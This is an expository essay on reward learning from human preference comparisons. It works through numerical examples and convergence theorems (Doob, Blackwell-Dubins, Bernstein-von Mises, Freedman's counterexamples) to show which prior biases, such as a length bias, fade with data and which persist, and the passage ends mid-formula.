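# Which initial biases in learned values fade with more data and which persist

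## What an initial bias in learned values is

In value learning, a machine learning system uses data to infer what people want, instead of following goals written by a programmer. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Their developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to give answers like the preferred ones. Every such system already has some bias before it receives the first comparison, perhaps towards long or confident answers.

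An initial bias is an error in the learned values that was present before the data under discussion arrived. It fades if it shrinks towards zero as relevant data accumulate. Whether a bias counts as initial depends on which data are under discussion. If a model learns to favor long answers at one stage of training, that preference is an initial bias for every later stage. Some initial biases fade within a few hundred observations and others persist however much data is added, so a developer who pays for more comparisons needs a way to tell them apart.

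### How a system learns values

The usual target of value learning is a reward function, a rule that gives every possible response a number, higher for better. People are poor at supplying such numbers directly. They find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer, and a learner can infer the numbers from many choices of that kind if it assumes some link between reward and choice. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

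P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one unit of reward gives a 73% chance of winning, two units 88% and three units 95%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

A reward model is trained to score responses as people would. Lambert (2025) describes the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it one unit below, in which case the weights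 move further. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences, and treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process.

The reward model is one part of a longer training sequence. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of web pages and other documents. The resulting base model completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompted a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, about the president in 2006, and it named George W. Bush, then rambled about state governors and an international convention on plant varieties. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example responses. Next, preference optimisation trains it towards responses that people or a reward model prefer.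 One common method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), has the model generate responses, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Another, DPO (direct preference optimisation), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood when the stage began.

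The amount of data differs greatly between training stages. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later post-training, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs. Some developers now train several specialist models and combine their skills in a single model at the end; Kimi K3 used nine specialists. Pretraining still uses many orders of magnitude more data than preference training, and each stage starts from the previous stage's weights.

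### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics gives the cleanest account of how a bias fades. A Bayesian learner keeps a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. The prior is the set of probabilities before the data, and the posterior is the set after. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that in fact arrived. For any two hypotheses, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, a form of Bayes' rule that the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* sets out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

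log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Suppose a learner weighs two hypotheses about how people choose between equally accurate answers. Under the first, people value length and choose the longer answer 73% of the time. Under the second, length is irrelevant and they choose it 50% of the time. The prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, which is 6.6 bits in base-2 log odds. The log odds rise by 0.55 bits each time somebody picks the longer answer and fall by 0.89 bits each time somebody picks the shorter one. If length is in fact irrelevant, people pick each equally often, so the log odds fall by an average of 0.17 bits per comparison and reach even odds after about 38 comparisons. That average is a KL divergence, which measures the average log-probability advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over a rival.

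Initial biases are expected to fade because the prior contributes a fixed amount to the sum while the evidence keeps growing. This can fail in two ways. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so more such observations add nothing. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, its log odds are minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence can raise them. Outside such cases, convergence theorems can guarantee consistency, meaning that the posterior concentrates on the truth as data grow without limit, though the speed varies. In Nuclear TALENT's coin-tossing exercise *When do priors matter?*, learners with different priors mostly agree after about 200 tosses if the coin's chance of heads is 0.4, but if the chance is 0.9, a learner with a strong prior takes much longer than the others.

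### The length example

Take a learner whose reward function has two terms:

reward = a × accuracy + b × length

The true values are a = 1 and b = 0, which means people want accurate answers and do not care how long they are. The learner starts with the correct value of a but is wrong about b. Its prior for b is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.04, so the true value is five standard deviations from the mean. Each observation is a reading of b with noise of variance 4.

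The figure of 4 is a reasonable stand-in for real comparisons, which yield only a winner and not a numerical reading of b. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the Fisher information in one comparison, a measure of how precisely a single observation can determine an unknown quantity. For a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, one choice carries at most 1/4 of a unit of information about the difference in rewards, and the reciprocal is a variance of 4. The maximum occurs when the two rewards are equal, as they are when two answers are equally accurate, one is a unit longer, and b is really zero.

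For normal distributions the update is a weighted average, and Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, give the general formula. Each source of information has a weight equal to one over its variance, so the prior weighs 1/0.04 = 25 and every observation weighs 1/4 = 0.25. After n observations,

estimate of b = (25 × 1 + 0.25n × average reading) / (25 + 0.25n)

The true value is zero, so the readings average zero apart from noise. After n readings, the expected remaining bias is therefore 25/(25 + 0.25n), or 1/(1 + n/100).

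| Observations | Bias left in b | Learner's own standard deviation for b | Extra length that offsets one unit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 unit |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 2 units |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 10 units |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 units |

This prior is worth 100 observations, because it takes that many to halve the bias. Strimmer Lab's *Bayesian learning in practise* calls this number the implicit data size of a prior. The bias shrinks more slowly later on, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 9,000 observations. The third column shows why the learner's own error bars are unreliable. After 100 observations, the estimate is about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the truth is still roughly three and a half standard deviations away.

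The number of comparisons needed to match a prior depends on which pairs are compared. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the information in a comparison, for a linear reward model, as p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature of interest, where p is the chance that one of the two responses wins. Pairs that differ by two units of length would carry four times as much information as pairs that differ by one, so the same prior would be worth only 25 comparisons. If one answer in each pair were so much more accurate that it won 90% of the time, a one-unit difference in length would carry 0.09 units of information instead of 0.25, and the prior would be worth about 280 comparisons.

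The example simplifies a real problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). All five models showed a length bias, but its direction varied, so the error in b can be positive or negative. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity, penalised them.

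### Four sources of an initial bias

The bias in the length example is a prior over rewards in the strict sense, an explicit probability distribution whose mean and variance anyone can inspect. Some working systems also have such a prior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a learner that has a normal distribution over its reward model's parameters and updates it after each comparison. The arithmetic above applies more or less directly to such a learner, and we can tell from the prior which hypotheses it rules out and roughly how much data it is equivalent to.

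Most reward models have no prior with a stated variance. They start from the weights of a language model, often billions of numbers, and any bias in those weights carries over. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama ranked words like "freedom" and "success" higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured "love" and "friends". More preference data narrowed the gap but did not always close it. People often call pretrained weights a prior, which works as a metaphor, but Bayes' rule does not govern how gradient descent changes them. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone how many comparisons it would take to offset a bias. That number depends on the training procedure, and finding it requires either a theory of the procedure or an experiment.

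Early training data can also cause an initial bias, for example through a skewed set of examples in supervised fine-tuning or a first batch of comparisons from unusual raters. If a Bayesian learner's model treats the observations as independent, its posterior depends on which observations arrived and not on their order. A learner with a flat prior on b that saw 100 misleading readings averaging 1 would end up with a posterior identical to the prior in the length example, with mean 1 and variance 0.04. A neural network's final state can also depend on the order and details of training, which is called path dependence, so a bad first batch may have more or less influence than its share of the data would suggest. Christian and colleagues cite a similar argument by Maini and colleagues, who hold that later training has to make a model unlearn harmful patterns from pretraining and does so poorly.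 Early data can also affect which data come later if the half-trained system helps choose the next comparisons.

The last source is a built-in assumption about how people choose. It is the easiest to overlook because it sits in the likelihood and looks like part of the method. The Bradley-Terry model treats every departure from a person's true ranking as random noise that depends only on the reward gap. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that real raters make systematic errors, such as anchoring on the first thing they read. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different problem. A person choosing between two cars considers how each will age, so the choice reflects expected consequences as well as immediate reward, and a standard learner can mistake a means for an end. In the length example,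 hurried raters might pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, although on reflection they would not care about length. The readings of b then average to a positive number, and the estimate converges to it. More data only narrows the error bars around that number. Xing shows that a consistent taste for a certain format can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly without being part of what people value on reflection, so a good fit does not rule out this bias.

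A chatbot's preference for long answers can come from several of these sources at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. Six checks together cover all the sources. Their order matters because a bias that passes the early checks can still persist if it fails a later one.

1. Make sure the prior's support, meaning the hypotheses it does not rule out, includes the truth.
2. Ask whether the space of possible reward functions is so large that even a prior which rules nothing out can keep the posterior away from the truth.
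3. Find out whether the disputed part of the reward is identifiable, that is, whether unlimited data of the kind collected could determine it; if every pair has equal length, no number of comparisons will correct b.
4. Test the assumption about how people choose, since a misspecified learner, one built on an assumption about the data that no setting of the model can make true, may settle on a wrong answer with growing confidence.
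5. Establish who chooses the data, because a learner that influences its own comparisons may never collect the ones that would correct it.
6. For a neural network, work out whether the training method, including any KL penalty, erases the starting point or carries it through to the finished model.

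## When more data is certain to overwhelm a prior, and how much it takes

The first of the six checks is whether the prior's support includes the truth. If it does, and the later checks also pass, more data will overwhelm the prior, however far it leans the wrong way. The later checks pass if a fixed, finite number of parameters describes every possible reward function, the data can tell these functions apart, and the learner's model of how people choose is correct. The amount of data needed depends less on the strength of the prior than one might expect, and more on how different the wrong hypothesis is from the right one.

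### How long a bias takes to fade

Return to a learner with two hypotheses about how people choose between equally accurate answers. Each comparison moves its log odds towards the truth by the KL divergence on average, measured here in natural logs. If people really pick the longer answer with probability p, and the rival hypothesis puts the figure at q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

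After n comparisons, the odds against the truth are about e^(−nD) times what they were at the start. They become even when nD equals the log of the prior odds, so

comparisons needed ≈ ln(prior odds against the truth) / D

Suppose a learner starts at odds of a million to one in favour of the hypothesis that people pick the longer answer 57% of the time, when in fact length makes no difference and they pick it 50% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, 57% corresponds to a lead of 0.28 units of reward, a mild preference for longer answers. The natural log of a million is 13.8. Each choice of the longer answer raises the log odds by ln(0.57/0.50) = 0.131, and each choice of the shorter one lowers them by 0.151. People choose each equally often, so the log odds fall by an average of 0.0099 per comparison. It therefore takes about 13.8/0.0099, or 1,400, comparisons to reach even odds, and another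 460 or so to reach 99 to 1 in favour of the truth.

| Rate under the biased hypothesis | KL divergence per comparison | Comparisons needed at 1,000 to 1 | At a million to 1 | At a billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.119 | 58 | 116 | 174 |
| 57% | 0.0099 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 34,500 | 69,000 | 104,000 |

Each thousandfold increase in the prior odds on the biased hypothesis adds the same number of comparisons, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the odds. The rate q under the biased hypothesis matters far more. When q is near 50%, the divergence is roughly 2(q − 0.5)², so halving the distance between q and 50% quadruples the number of comparisons. It can therefore take more comparisons to correct a moderate belief in a slight bias than a dogmatic belief in a large one, though the slight bias also does less harm while it lasts.

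The formula gives an average, and single runs vary widely. Each comparison's contribution to the log odds has a standard deviation of 0.141, about fourteen times its mean, so after 1,400 comparisons the log odds have a standard deviation of about 5.3, and roughly half of learners would still favour the wrong hypothesis. A developer who wants a 97.5% chance that the learner favours the correct hypothesis needs about 2,900 comparisons.

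The same arithmetic explains the length example, where the learner had a normal prior for b with mean 1 and variance 0.04. That prior's density is e^12.5 times higher at b = 1 than at the true value of zero. Each reading has variance 4, so the divergence between its distributions under those two values of b is 1/8. Dividing the exponent, 12.5, by 1/8 gives 100, the number of observations that brought the estimate halfway to the truth.

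Most learners weigh many hypotheses at once, and the ones nearest the truth take longest to eliminate. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) reviews conditions under which the posterior probability of a set of wrong hypotheses falls exponentially as observations accumulate. The set must lie at a clear distance from the truth, and the prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any KL divergence of the truth, however small.

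Even then, the prior's term stays in the sum. Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, imagines two people who start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for some claim and then see identical evidence. Their log odds always differ by 4.39. When the first person reaches 0.99, the second is at 0.99988 and thinks the claim is about 80 times less likely to be false. The difference between their probabilities still shrinks to zero as evidence for the claim accumulates, so the prior eventually stops mattering for most decisions. It still matters for decisions that depend on very small probabilities, such as whether to risk an action that would be disastrous if an unlikely hypothesis were true.

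### Priors of exactly zero

If the truth has a prior probability of zero, the log prior odds in the formula above are infinite, and so is the number of comparisons needed.

Few developers would assign a value zero prior probability on purpose. They usually do it by restricting a parameter's range. Suppose a developer is convinced that people like length at least a little, and gives b a uniform prior between 0.5 and 1.5. The true value is still zero. As readings that average zero accumulate, the posterior concentrates just above the lower limit. After 10,000 readings, its mean is about 0.5008 and its standard deviation 0.0008, so it is extremely narrow but off by half a unit. A posterior concentrated at the edge of its allowed range is a good sign of this fault. A reward model that leaves out a feature has a similar problem, since it gives probability zero to every nonzero weight on that feature,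 but there is no edge to inspect.

A continuous prior also gives probability zero to b = 0, as it does to every other exact value. This is harmless as long as every interval around the truth, however narrow, has positive probability, which is what it means for the truth to be in the prior's support in the weak sense. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, cites a result by Freedman that for independent repetitions of a process with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true chances if and only if they are in the prior's support. The result applies to repeated choices of one kind between two answers, since each choice has only two possible outcomes. With infinitely many possible outcomes, support in the weak sense is necessary but no longer sufficient.

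### Doob's theorem

More general theorems cover priors that spread over a continuum of values and data of almost any type. Joseph Doob published the first in 1949, with little more than an outline of a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, proves it in full under four conditions:

- The possible observations and the possible parameter values θ each form a Borel subset of a complete separable metric space. Finite lists of ordinary numbers qualify.
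- For every measurable set A of observations, its probability P_θ(A) is a measurable function of θ.
- The model is identifiable, so different values of θ give different distributions P_θ.
- Given θ, the observations X₁, X₂, … are independent draws from P_θ.

Write Π for the prior. There is then a set of parameter values, with prior probability one, on which the posterior is consistent. For every true value θ₀ in that set and every neighbourhood B of θ₀,

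Π(B | X₁, …, X_n) → 1 as n → ∞

with probability one under P_θ₀. The posterior mean of any function g(θ) with a finite prior expectation also converges to its true value, again outside a set of prior probability zero.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner's current estimate of g(θ) equals the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by the learner's own probabilities. The successive estimates therefore form a martingale, and martingales of this type converge. Here the limit is the estimate the learner would make from the entire infinite sequence of observations. That sequence fixes the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome. These frequencies determine P_θ, which determines θ by identifiability, so the limit is the true value of g(θ).

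The weakness of Doob's theorem is that consistency can fail on a set of values to which the prior gives zero probability. If a prior puts all its mass on one value, the theorem applies but consistency holds only at that value. Miller replies that this shows the theorem is unhelpful for a badly chosen prior. When θ is a finite list of numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But Miller concedes that the theorem cannot establish consistency at any particular point. This limitation partly motivated Schwartz's later theorem, which places a stronger condition on the prior.

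### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two learners with different priors will come to agree if they see the same data and neither rules out what the other considers possible. Their theorem concerns forecasts, and parameters need not come into it. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners give to whole infinite sequences of observations. The total variation distance between them is their largest disagreement about any event:

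d(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the learners agree on everything and 1 if they disagree as much as possible. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When that holds, and both learners have well-defined conditional probabilities given the past,

d(P(· | X₁, …, X_n), Q(· | X₁, …, X_n)) → 0 as n → ∞

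with probability one according to Q. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, each learner gives probability one to their agreement. The observations need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. The condition cannot be weakened, since Kalai and Lehrer showed that it is necessary as well as sufficient, as Stewart and Nielsen note in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*.

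QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability Q assigns to the first n observations divided by the probability P assigns to them. Under P, this ratio is a martingale and converges to a finite limit. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit is positive with probability one under Q. Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, later observations can hardly favour one learner's forecasts over the other's, so the forecasts must be nearly the same.

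The lecture then follows two learners watching one coin. The sceptic starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior, whose average chance of heads is 11%, and the optimist with Beta(8, 1), whose average is 89%. After n tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), or about one percentage point after 600 tosses. Total variation distance is a much stricter test because it compares their forecasts for the entire endless sequence of future tosses, over which small differences add up. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance fell from 0.99 to only 0.23 over 600 tosses. In a second simulation, QuantEcon drew each coin's chance of heads from the sceptic's prior, and the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement came slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, where the optimist's prior density is close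 to zero. If one learner is certain that the chance of heads is 30% and another is certain that it is 75%, the distance between them stays at 1 however many tosses they see.

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not apply to the 65% coin. Both priors are continuous, so both learners give probability zero to the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to exactly 0.65. A conclusion that holds with probability one under their priors could fail on all of those sequences. QuantEcon points out that agreement in this case follows from a different theorem.

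### Why the prior fades faster than the noise

That theorem is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which describes the posterior at a fixed true value θ₀. The classical version covers independent observations from a correctly specified model with a fixed, finite number of parameters. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) states it with two further conditions on the model:

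- Near θ₀ the log likelihood is approximately quadratic, a property called local asymptotic normality, and the Fisher information I is positive.
- Statistical tests exist that separate θ₀ from all values outside any given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that vanish as data accumulate.

The prior must be "thick" at θ₀, which *The semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for regression models with symmetric errors* (2016) defines as having a continuous and strictly positive density nearby. For a single parameter, the conclusion is then

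d(posterior, Normal(θ̂, 1/(nI))) → 0 in probability

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes no use of the prior. Any two learners with thick priors end up close to the same normal distribution and hence to each other.

The reason is that the log posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, and only the log likelihood grows. Near its peak it is about −nI(θ − θ̂)²/2, so nearly all the posterior lies in a window whose width is of order 1/√n. Across so narrow a window, a smooth log prior is almost a straight line with some slope s. Adding s(θ − θ̂) to the quadratic and completing the square moves the peak to

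θ̂ + s/(nI)

The prior thus shifts the estimate by an amount of order 1/n, while the random error in θ̂ is 1/√(nI), of order 1/√n. The shift therefore shrinks relative to the random error as n grows. For QuantEcon's two learners, the formula gives a gap of 7/n between their estimates, while the exact gap is 7/(n + 9).

In the length example, the bias remaining after n readings is 100/(100 + n), and the random error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2√n/(100 + n). The bias halves after 100 readings but is not as small as the random error until 2,500, when both are about 0.04. It is half the size of the random error after 10,000 readings and a tenth after 250,000. These numbers are in line with simulations in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013), where the normal approximation became accurate after several hundred to several thousand observations.

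Positive Fisher information is essential here, and pairs of equal length provide none about b.

### Can a learner trust its own convergence?

Bayesian theory allows people to start from any coherent prior, which seems to make their conclusions a matter of taste. Leonard Savage and other Bayesians used convergence theorems to answer this old objection. Savage argued that the differences are temporary, because people who update on the same evidence will almost surely reach agreement, and the truth. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, sets out the main complaint against this answer, which Clark Glymour and John Earman both made. "Almost surely" means with probability one according to the learner's own prior, so the theorems prove that a Bayesian is certain of converging, not that it will converge.

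Belot turned this complaint into a charge of "orgulity", an old word for pride. In Belot's example, a learner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number. Any finite run of digits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuations would bring the probability of "yes" to at least one half and others would bring it below. An adversary can then alternate forever between digits that raise the probability to at least one half and digits that lower it again, so the learner never settles on an answer.

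Belot proves that the sequences that defeat an open-minded learner in this way are topologically typical, in the sense that all the other sequences form a meagre set (a countable union of nowhere dense sets). Yet the learner assigns probability zero to its own failure. Belot concludes that Bayesian theory is seriously flawed as an account of rationality, because it requires learners to be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical.

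Much of the debate since then has been about what Belot's argument requires. Huttegger, and later Cisewski and colleagues, read it as a rule that topologically large sets should have positive probability. Cisewski and colleagues rejected the rule because of its consequences. Even the usual model of a fair coin violates it, because the model gives probability one to the set of sequences in which half the tosses are heads in the long run, and that set is meagre (topologically small). Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that this reply doesn't address Belot's argument, which only needs modesty to be permissible, while Bayesian theory forbids it.

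Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers this weaker version by giving up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without that axiom, a learner may give positive probability to its own failure. Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend this approach. But the standard proofs of convergence rely on countable additivity, and a Bayesian who gives it up can no longer use Savage's answer without further assumptions.

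I think the charge has little force for a reward function with a few parameters, and Belot's own examples suggest why. Belot classes estimating a coin's bias as an easy problem, where typical Bayesian learners converge whichever hypothesis is true. Freedman's result and the Bernstein-von Mises theorem give guarantees under the true process, which do not depend on the probability the learner assigns to its own convergence. Glymour and Earman's complaint applies to Doob's theorem, and it matters most when the set of hypotheses under which the learner fails to converge might be large.

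Even in the easy cases, the data could mislead forever, since a fair coin could in principle keep landing heads only a third of the time. Nielsen proves that Bayesian updating is sure to converge, without exception, only if the prior probabilities of the evidence stay above some positive bound. Long runs of comparisons violate that requirement. If people choose at random between two answers, each choice halves the probability of the exact sequence so far.

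### Shared evidence that drives learners apart

Beliefs that converge in the long run can still move further apart in the short run. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two pollsters and an election with four candidates, the first two from one party and the last two from another. One pollster gives the candidates chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4. The other gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Both then learn that the first and third candidates have won their primaries. The first pollster's probability of a win for the first party falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and the second pollster's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake, since the first pollster thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has nominated its stronger one.

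Evidence polarises two learners about a hypothesis exactly when their likelihood ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, so that it supports the hypothesis for one learner and counts against it for the other. This cannot happen with two precise hypotheses, such as rates of 50% and 57%, if both learners use the same model of choice. It can happen with a broad hypothesis such as "people value length", because each learner uses its own prior to average the likelihood over many values of b. It can also happen when learners are unsure what a choice signals.

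Nielsen and Stewart show that unlimited evidence can lead two learners, with probabilities P and Q, either to merge or to polarise. Polarising means that the distance between their probabilities tends to 1. The result assumes that Q can update on any finite evidence that P can, and that the evidence eventually settles every event in question. Nielsen and Stewart split P into a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a share 1 − δ on events to which Q gives probability zero. Under P, the learners merge with probability δ and polarise with probability 1 − δ, so stable partial disagreement has probability zero.

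Polarisation in this sense can be harmless. Suppose one learner gives probability 0.9 to a continuous spread of values for b and 0.1 to b being exactly zero, while another has only the continuous spread. Here δ is 0.9. If b is exactly zero, the first learner becomes sure of it and the second still gives that exact value probability zero, so the distance between them tends to 1. But the second learner's posterior also concentrates around zero, and soon the two make nearly the same forecast for the next comparison. The disagreement has practical consequences if a prior rules out an interval around the truth, as the uniform prior between 0.5 and 1.5 does.

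Nielsen and Stewart object that absolute continuity assumes a great deal of initial agreement, and they see no reason why rational people should satisfy it. The objection seems weaker for artificial learners, because a developer can choose priors with positive density over the same parameters. The merging theorem also assumes that both learners are certain of what they have observed. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid", and shows that merging does not generally hold when the evidence is "fluid".

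### The sign of a fading prior

A developer can test whether a prior is fading by giving two learners different priors and the same comparisons. In the length example, let one learner's prior for b have mean 1 and the other's mean −1, both with variance 0.04. Both learners give the same weight to the same readings, so the readings cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other:

gap between the estimates = 2 / (1 + n/100)

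The gap should fall from 2 to 1 after 100 readings, to 0.2 after 900 and to 0.02 after 9,900, whatever the readings are. On logarithmic axes, the later part of the curve is a straight line with slope −1. With two discrete hypotheses, the developer can plot the log odds instead. In the 57% case, the log odds should fall by an average of 0.0099 per comparison, and the lines for learners with different prior odds should be parallel.

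If the gap levels off, more data of the same kind will not close it. For instance, if the second learner instead starts with the uniform prior between 0.5 and 1.5, the gap settles at 0.5, because the first learner's estimate goes to zero while the second's stops at 0.5, the lowest value its prior allows.

If the gap between two learners' estimates closes at the expected rate, the prior has stopped mattering, but the learners may still agree on a wrong estimate. For example, hurried raters who favour longer answers would shift both estimates by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

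## Why an open-minded prior can still win when possibilities are infinite

The guarantees so far assume that a short list of numbers can describe any possible reward function. This assumption fails for many learners, such as those that treat the reward as an arbitrary function of the response or estimate how a value is distributed across a whole population. Statisticians call these problems nonparametric because no fixed, finite list of numbers is enough to specify the function or distribution. In such problems, a prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth and still lead to a wrong answer that unlimited data will not correct.

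An open-minded prior can still outweigh the data because it has to spread a total probability of one over infinitely many hypotheses. The hypotheses near the truth may get too small a share, or they may be near it in a sense that does not help them predict the data.

### Freedman's counterexamples

David Freedman published the best-known early example in 1963. The observations are positive integers drawn independently from an unknown distribution, like rolls of a die with infinitely many faces. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes this as the simplest natural nonparametric problem. Suppose the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

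Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, explains Freedman's construction. The prior puts all its probability on two infinite sequences of distributions, one approaching the truth and the other the wrong answer. As data accumulate, the posterior moves further along both sequences. But Freedman made the prior weights on the first sequence shrink so quickly that its total share of the posterior tends to zero. With more prior weight far along that sequence, the posterior would have been consistent.

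A second construction, from 1965, answers the possible objection that Freedman had to know the truth to design the prior. Half the prior goes to a single distribution Q that gives every integer a positive probability. The other half is spread over distributions that each give at least one integer a probability of zero. One of these might match the truth almost perfectly except that it gives the number 1,000 a probability of zero. It predicts very well until the first 1,000 turns up, and then Bayes' rule eliminates it. If the truth gives every integer a positive probability, each of these hypotheses is eventually eliminated, and Q is the only one that never is. For a suitable choice of weights, the posterior probability of Q therefore tends to one, however badly Q describes the data.

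Freedman used this idea to prove that inconsistency is typical in the topological sense. The pairs of a truth and a prior for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, which is small in the same sense that Belot used. For a typical pair, the posterior never settles, even on a wrong answer. As the sample grows, the expected posterior probability of any open set of distributions, however far from the truth, repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one.

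This does not contradict Doob's theorem, since each prior still gives probability zero to the truths at which it fails. It also has little bearing on the priors people actually choose. Freedman showed how to build priors for the infinite die that are consistent whatever the truth is. The learner can specify almost any opinion about the first few hundred integers, then divide the remaining probability among the other integers by a series of independent random cuts, like breaking pieces off a stick. Such priors can approximate any other prior, so every inconsistent prior has a consistent one close to it. Kleijn concludes that the counterexamples do not discredit Bayesian methods. They show that Doob's theorem needs an extra condition to hold at every truth, and Lorraine Schwartz had already found one when the 1965 result appeared.

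### A failure with an ordinary prior

Many Bayesians dismissed Freedman's priors as ones nobody would use. Diaconis and Freedman answered with priors that practising statisticians had proposed. In their example, a learner estimates a location θ from readings X = θ + error, knowing only that the error distribution is symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is a standard normal distribution. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions, which has a central guess and a number for how strongly the learner trusts that guess. Here the guess is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and the process is adjusted to produce only symmetric distributions.

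Diaconis and Freedman found that this learner fails for a certain smooth distribution of errors, which has its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on either side. When the true θ is zero, the estimate ends up near some positive number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The ordinary mean or median of the readings would converge to the right answer.

The learner fails because it ends up treating the errors as though they followed the Cauchy guess. It then favours the values of θ that minimise the average of ln(1 + (X − θ)²). Suppose for simplicity that the errors are always either +2 or −2. The average is ln 5, or 1.61, at the true value, θ = 0, but 1.39 at θ = ±1.73. The difference of 0.22 accumulates with every reading, so after 100 readings the likelihood is about five billion times higher at the wrong values than at the true one. Diaconis and Freedman used a distribution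 that smooths the points at +2 and −2 into bumps.

The same prior works well if the true distribution of errors rises to a single peak and then falls, as most people would expect. But Diaconis and Freedman warn that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They recommend testing a prior on imaginary data before using it. For a reward learner, a developer would pick several plausible sets of values, simulate the choices that people with those values would make, and check whether the posterior recovers the values.

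### Learning how far to trust a guess

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a mistake that is much easier to make, which Linero came across while reviewing other people's work. It involves a learner that starts with a guess and uses the data to determine how much weight to give that guess.

Suppose people differ in how much they value length, and the learner wants to know the distribution of b across the population. To keep things simple, each observation is one person's exact value of b. The true distribution is continuous, with a mean of zero. The learner's guess, H, is a continuous distribution with a mean of 1. Its prior is a Dirichlet process centred on H with strength α, and after N observations the posterior has its centre at

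α/(α + N) × H + N/(α + N) × (distribution of the observed values)

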